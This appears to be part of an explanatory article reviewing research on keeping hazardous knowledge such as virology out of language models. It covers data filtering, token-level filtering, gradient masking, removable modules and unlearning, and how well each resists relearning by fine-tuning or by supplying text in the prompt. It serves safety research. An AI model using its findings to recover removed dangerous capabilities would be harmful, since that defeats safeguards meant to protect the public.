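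A model can still use a fact that has been removed from its weights if the fact appears in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a paper's abstract in the prompt, models trained on filtered data answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements data filtering, but no combination of defenses withstood retraining and supplied text together. The ability to use supplied text could be an advantage for a company that hosts its own model, because the company could give vetted users access to a database of sensitive material and deny it to everyone else.

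O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the filtered-out material with falsehoods. They had Claude rewrite biology papers to be wrong and added them to the last stage of pretraining. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. They suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well. They also say that Claude rewrote each paper separately, so the falsehoods may not have formed a coherent account. Slocum and colleagues avoided that problem by basing all the documents for each claim on a single description.

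### What the 33% is a percentage of

Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported that filtering cut a model's score on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%. The score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. These were four-option questions, so guessing would get 25%, and the researchers measured the fall against the part of the score above that:

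(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Filtering cut the model's advantage over guessing by a third, but its score fell by only 2.9 percentage points. The unfiltered model had little of the targeted knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show how much filtering would lower the score of a model that would otherwise reach 80%. The researchers found no significant loss in other abilities, and they left testing the filtered model's resistance to retraining for future work.

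They also found that a classifier that does well in testing can still be a poor filter. Prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate of six methods for spotting harmful documents, but it was too expensive to use on the whole pretraining set. When they used it only to recheck documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than a model trained without any filtering. Their accuracy test used machine-written documents, which may differ too much from real web pages.

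### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter keeps or discards a whole page, even when only one paragraph is a problem. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving the rest of biology. In one version, the medical tokens stay in the text, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In a stricter version, a placeholder also replaces them.

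The filtered models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and each was compared with an unfiltered model. On medical text, an unfiltered model would need only about one seven-thousandth of the training compute to reach the same loss as the largest model trained with the stricter filtering. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

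The largest models also differed in how easily they could relearn medicine. The model trained with the placeholder needed 13 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with the unfiltered model as a model that had undergone RMU. A model trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many as the RMU model, so document filtering was only modestly better than unlearning at preventing relearning in this test.

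*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with active suppression during pretraining, and also tests this on medicine. In its smallest model (113 million weights), suppression alone made medical knowledge harder to restore by fine-tuning. Adding document filtering gave a much better tradeoff between this resistance and general performance, because the model was no longer being trained to both learn from medical documents and suppress their content.

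### How much slow relearning proves

In these comparisons, slow relearning counts as evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenge that assumption in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, because the speed of relearning also depends on how a network's weights are arranged, and many arrangements give exactly the same outputs. In the two-weight example, the output is zero whenever a is zero, whatever the value of b, but the speed of learning depends on b.

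Rosati and colleagues tested this on the *Deep Ignorance* models. They changed the filtered model's weights in a way that took little compute and left its outputs the same. The model then learned a set of biology questions about as well as the unfiltered model in a run of under 300 steps. On questions outside that set, the gap between the two models narrowed but didn't close. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to retraining.

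That conclusion goes further than their evidence. They trained the models for far fewer than the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues used, and on test questions rather than papers. But the result still weakens any argument based on speed alone. When a model recovers facts that the retraining text never mentions, as in Deeb and Roger's test, that is stronger evidence that the knowledge was already in the weights.

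A filtered model can learn what it missed if it is later trained on enough of the withheld data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studied a model with 3 billion weights that predicts properties of proteins. A version trained without data on viruses did worse on viral proteins than an unfiltered version. After it was trained on the withheld data and given the same final fine-tuning, it showed no measurable gap. Filtering can keep knowledge out of the released weights, but someone who has the withheld data and the means to train on it can add that knowledge later.

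### Confining biology to a few units

Filtering discards material that some users legitimately need. It also fails whenever the filter misses a document, because the model then learns from that document normally. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes selective gradient masking, which keeps the material in training but confines what the model learns from it to units that can later be deleted.

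They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to make biology removable. In each block of the network, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. What happens in a training step depends on the label of the text:

- **Biology.** The whole network predicts each token, and the program computes a gradient for every weight. It then sets the gradients outside the biology units to zero, so only the biology units change.
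- **Not biology.** The program switches the biology units off before the network makes its predictions, then updates the other weights. This trains the network to work without the biology units.
- **No confident label.** The whole network makes the predictions and every weight can change. In this experiment, 90% of the non-biology text fell into this group.

After training, the researchers set the biology weights to zero. They then retrained this model and several others on an equal mixture of biology and other text and measured how long each took to match the biology performance of a model trained on everything.

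| Method | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after pretraining | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Selective gradient masking was as hard to reverse as the stricter filter, and the model kept more of what it had learned from articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. But an ordinary model would reach the same general performance with about 5% less training.

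The method's main advantage is that it works even when some of the data to be removed is unlabeled. In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the Spanish, and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. After they deleted the Spanish units, the model was only as good at Spanish as one trained normally on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or about 0.7% of the unlabeled total.

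Much of the learning from the unlabeled text evidently went into the Spanish units. Even without a label, Spanish text changed those units more strongly than English text did. Labeled examples had already made the units respond to Spanish, so further Spanish text mostly adjusted the same units.

### Modules that can be switched on and off

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this idea to several subjects at once. Their method is called GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It adds small modules to every feed-forward layer, one for each sensitive subject, alongside a large core that is always on. The output of a layer is

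h(out) = E(core) + Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ

where Eᵢ is the output of module i, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

When a batch of text is about virology, the core and the virology module make the predictions together, and the other modules stay off. The program always updates the virology module. It also updates the core and the rest of the shared network with a set probability (one half in the main experiment). When a batch is general text, the program always updates the core, and one time in five it also switches on and updates a randomly chosen module. This teaches the core to work whether or not a module is on.

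Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a simpler version in which only the module learns from virology text. Updating the core on that text more often also makes the model better at virology when the module is on, but leaves more virology knowledge in the model after a developer deletes the module.

Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on general text and four special subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized private code). Each subject has a module that can be switched on or off, so one training run gives 16 (2⁴) versions of the model. Filtering the training data instead would require a separate run for each version.

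The researchers scored each model by compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. In an early test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines after the researchers switched off that topic's module. A model trained without that topic scored 0.65. Neither score was near zero, because training on stories in general helps a model predict stories on any topic.

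In the larger models, switching off a module removed a subject about as well as filtering did, both before and after the researchers retrained the models on that subject. MaxEnt, used as an ordinary unlearning method, lost most of its effect after the same retraining. But the retraining used only about 500,000 tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues say that an attacker with much more data or computing power should be able to recover part of the knowledge.

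The largest GRAM model had 5 billion weights, and the researchers trained only one at that size. The larger the GRAM model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects. But Roland and colleagues note that larger GRAM models were still better at those subjects than smaller ones.

All of these scores measure how well a model predicts the next token. They don't show whether someone could use the model to design an experiment or break into a computer. The researchers also don't know whether the separation would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model.

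A simpler method did almost as well. The researchers pretrained a core model without the special subjects, then trained a LoRA add-on for each one. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so deleting an add-on removes what it learned. GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on at once, which made the LoRA models worse, and when labels were missing. With half of the labels hidden, GRAM scored lower on the subjects it was meant to lose (0.60) than LoRA and filtering did (both 0.85).

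### The cost of choosing in advance

Filtering, gradient masking and GRAM require a developer to decide before pretraining what might need to be removed. A broad filter discards useful text. Shilov and colleagues point out that one biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A narrower filter would discard less useful text but miss more hazardous documents.

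Removable modules make missing labels less damaging, but the tests may overstate this benefit. The experimenters chose which labels to hide, whereas a real classifier may consistently miss certain documents, such as those in rare languages or with unusual terms. Labeled examples might not teach a module to respond to those documents. Roland and colleagues list this kind of error as an open question.

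Better labels can't help when the wanted and unwanted abilities depend on the same knowledge. A virology module may contain knowledge needed both to make a vaccine and to make a virus more dangerous. Switching the module off removes both abilities, so GRAM controls who gets the module rather than separating the two uses. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible for some abilities, whatever the method.

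Removing a subject can also damage a model's knowledge of related ones. Chen and colleagues found that an overly strict weapons filter mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, and Rathi and Radford's medical filter slightly lowered scores in biology. If a developer preserves those related subjects, a capable model may be able to work out some of the removed material from them, as Barez and colleagues warned about dangerous chemistry.

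Filtering may also be a poor way to prevent bad habits. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier work in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behavior. They suggest that models learn precise scientific facts from relatively few documents, whereas a tendency to insult people or comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If so, removing stories about scheming AI systems would be less effective at preventing scheming than removing virology papers is at preventing a model from helping with viruses.

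### When the rule comes after pretraining

Filtering can't undo what a model has already learned from a document, and a developer can delete a module only if it was created before training. A developer whose model has a virology module could delete it in response to a new law, but couldn't do the same for a topic that has no module, such as cake temperatures.

Training the model on other text won't reliably remove the old material either, as Rosati and colleagues show with a single-weight model. The weight starts at 0, and one sensitive example moves it to +0.1 or −0.1, depending on the answer. Fifty harmless examples then each shrink it by a tenth, leaving it at about +0.0005 or −0.0005. The output is practically zero in both cases, but anyone who can read the weight can still tell the answer from its sign.

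Distillation can still help after pretraining because it starts from a finished model, but the developer must first suppress the unwanted behavior well and then pay for much of another training run. A developer who already has a filtered model can also teach it new rules later. Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. Models trained with the placeholder refused medical questions twice as often as unfiltered models, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford think a model can easily learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. But models trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

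A prompt or a removable LoRA add-on is usually enough for a rule that only has to override a habit, like the bakery's rule of adding 100 degrees. Distilling a new network to remove 350°F would take far more compute, and the developer would still have to teach it 450°F.
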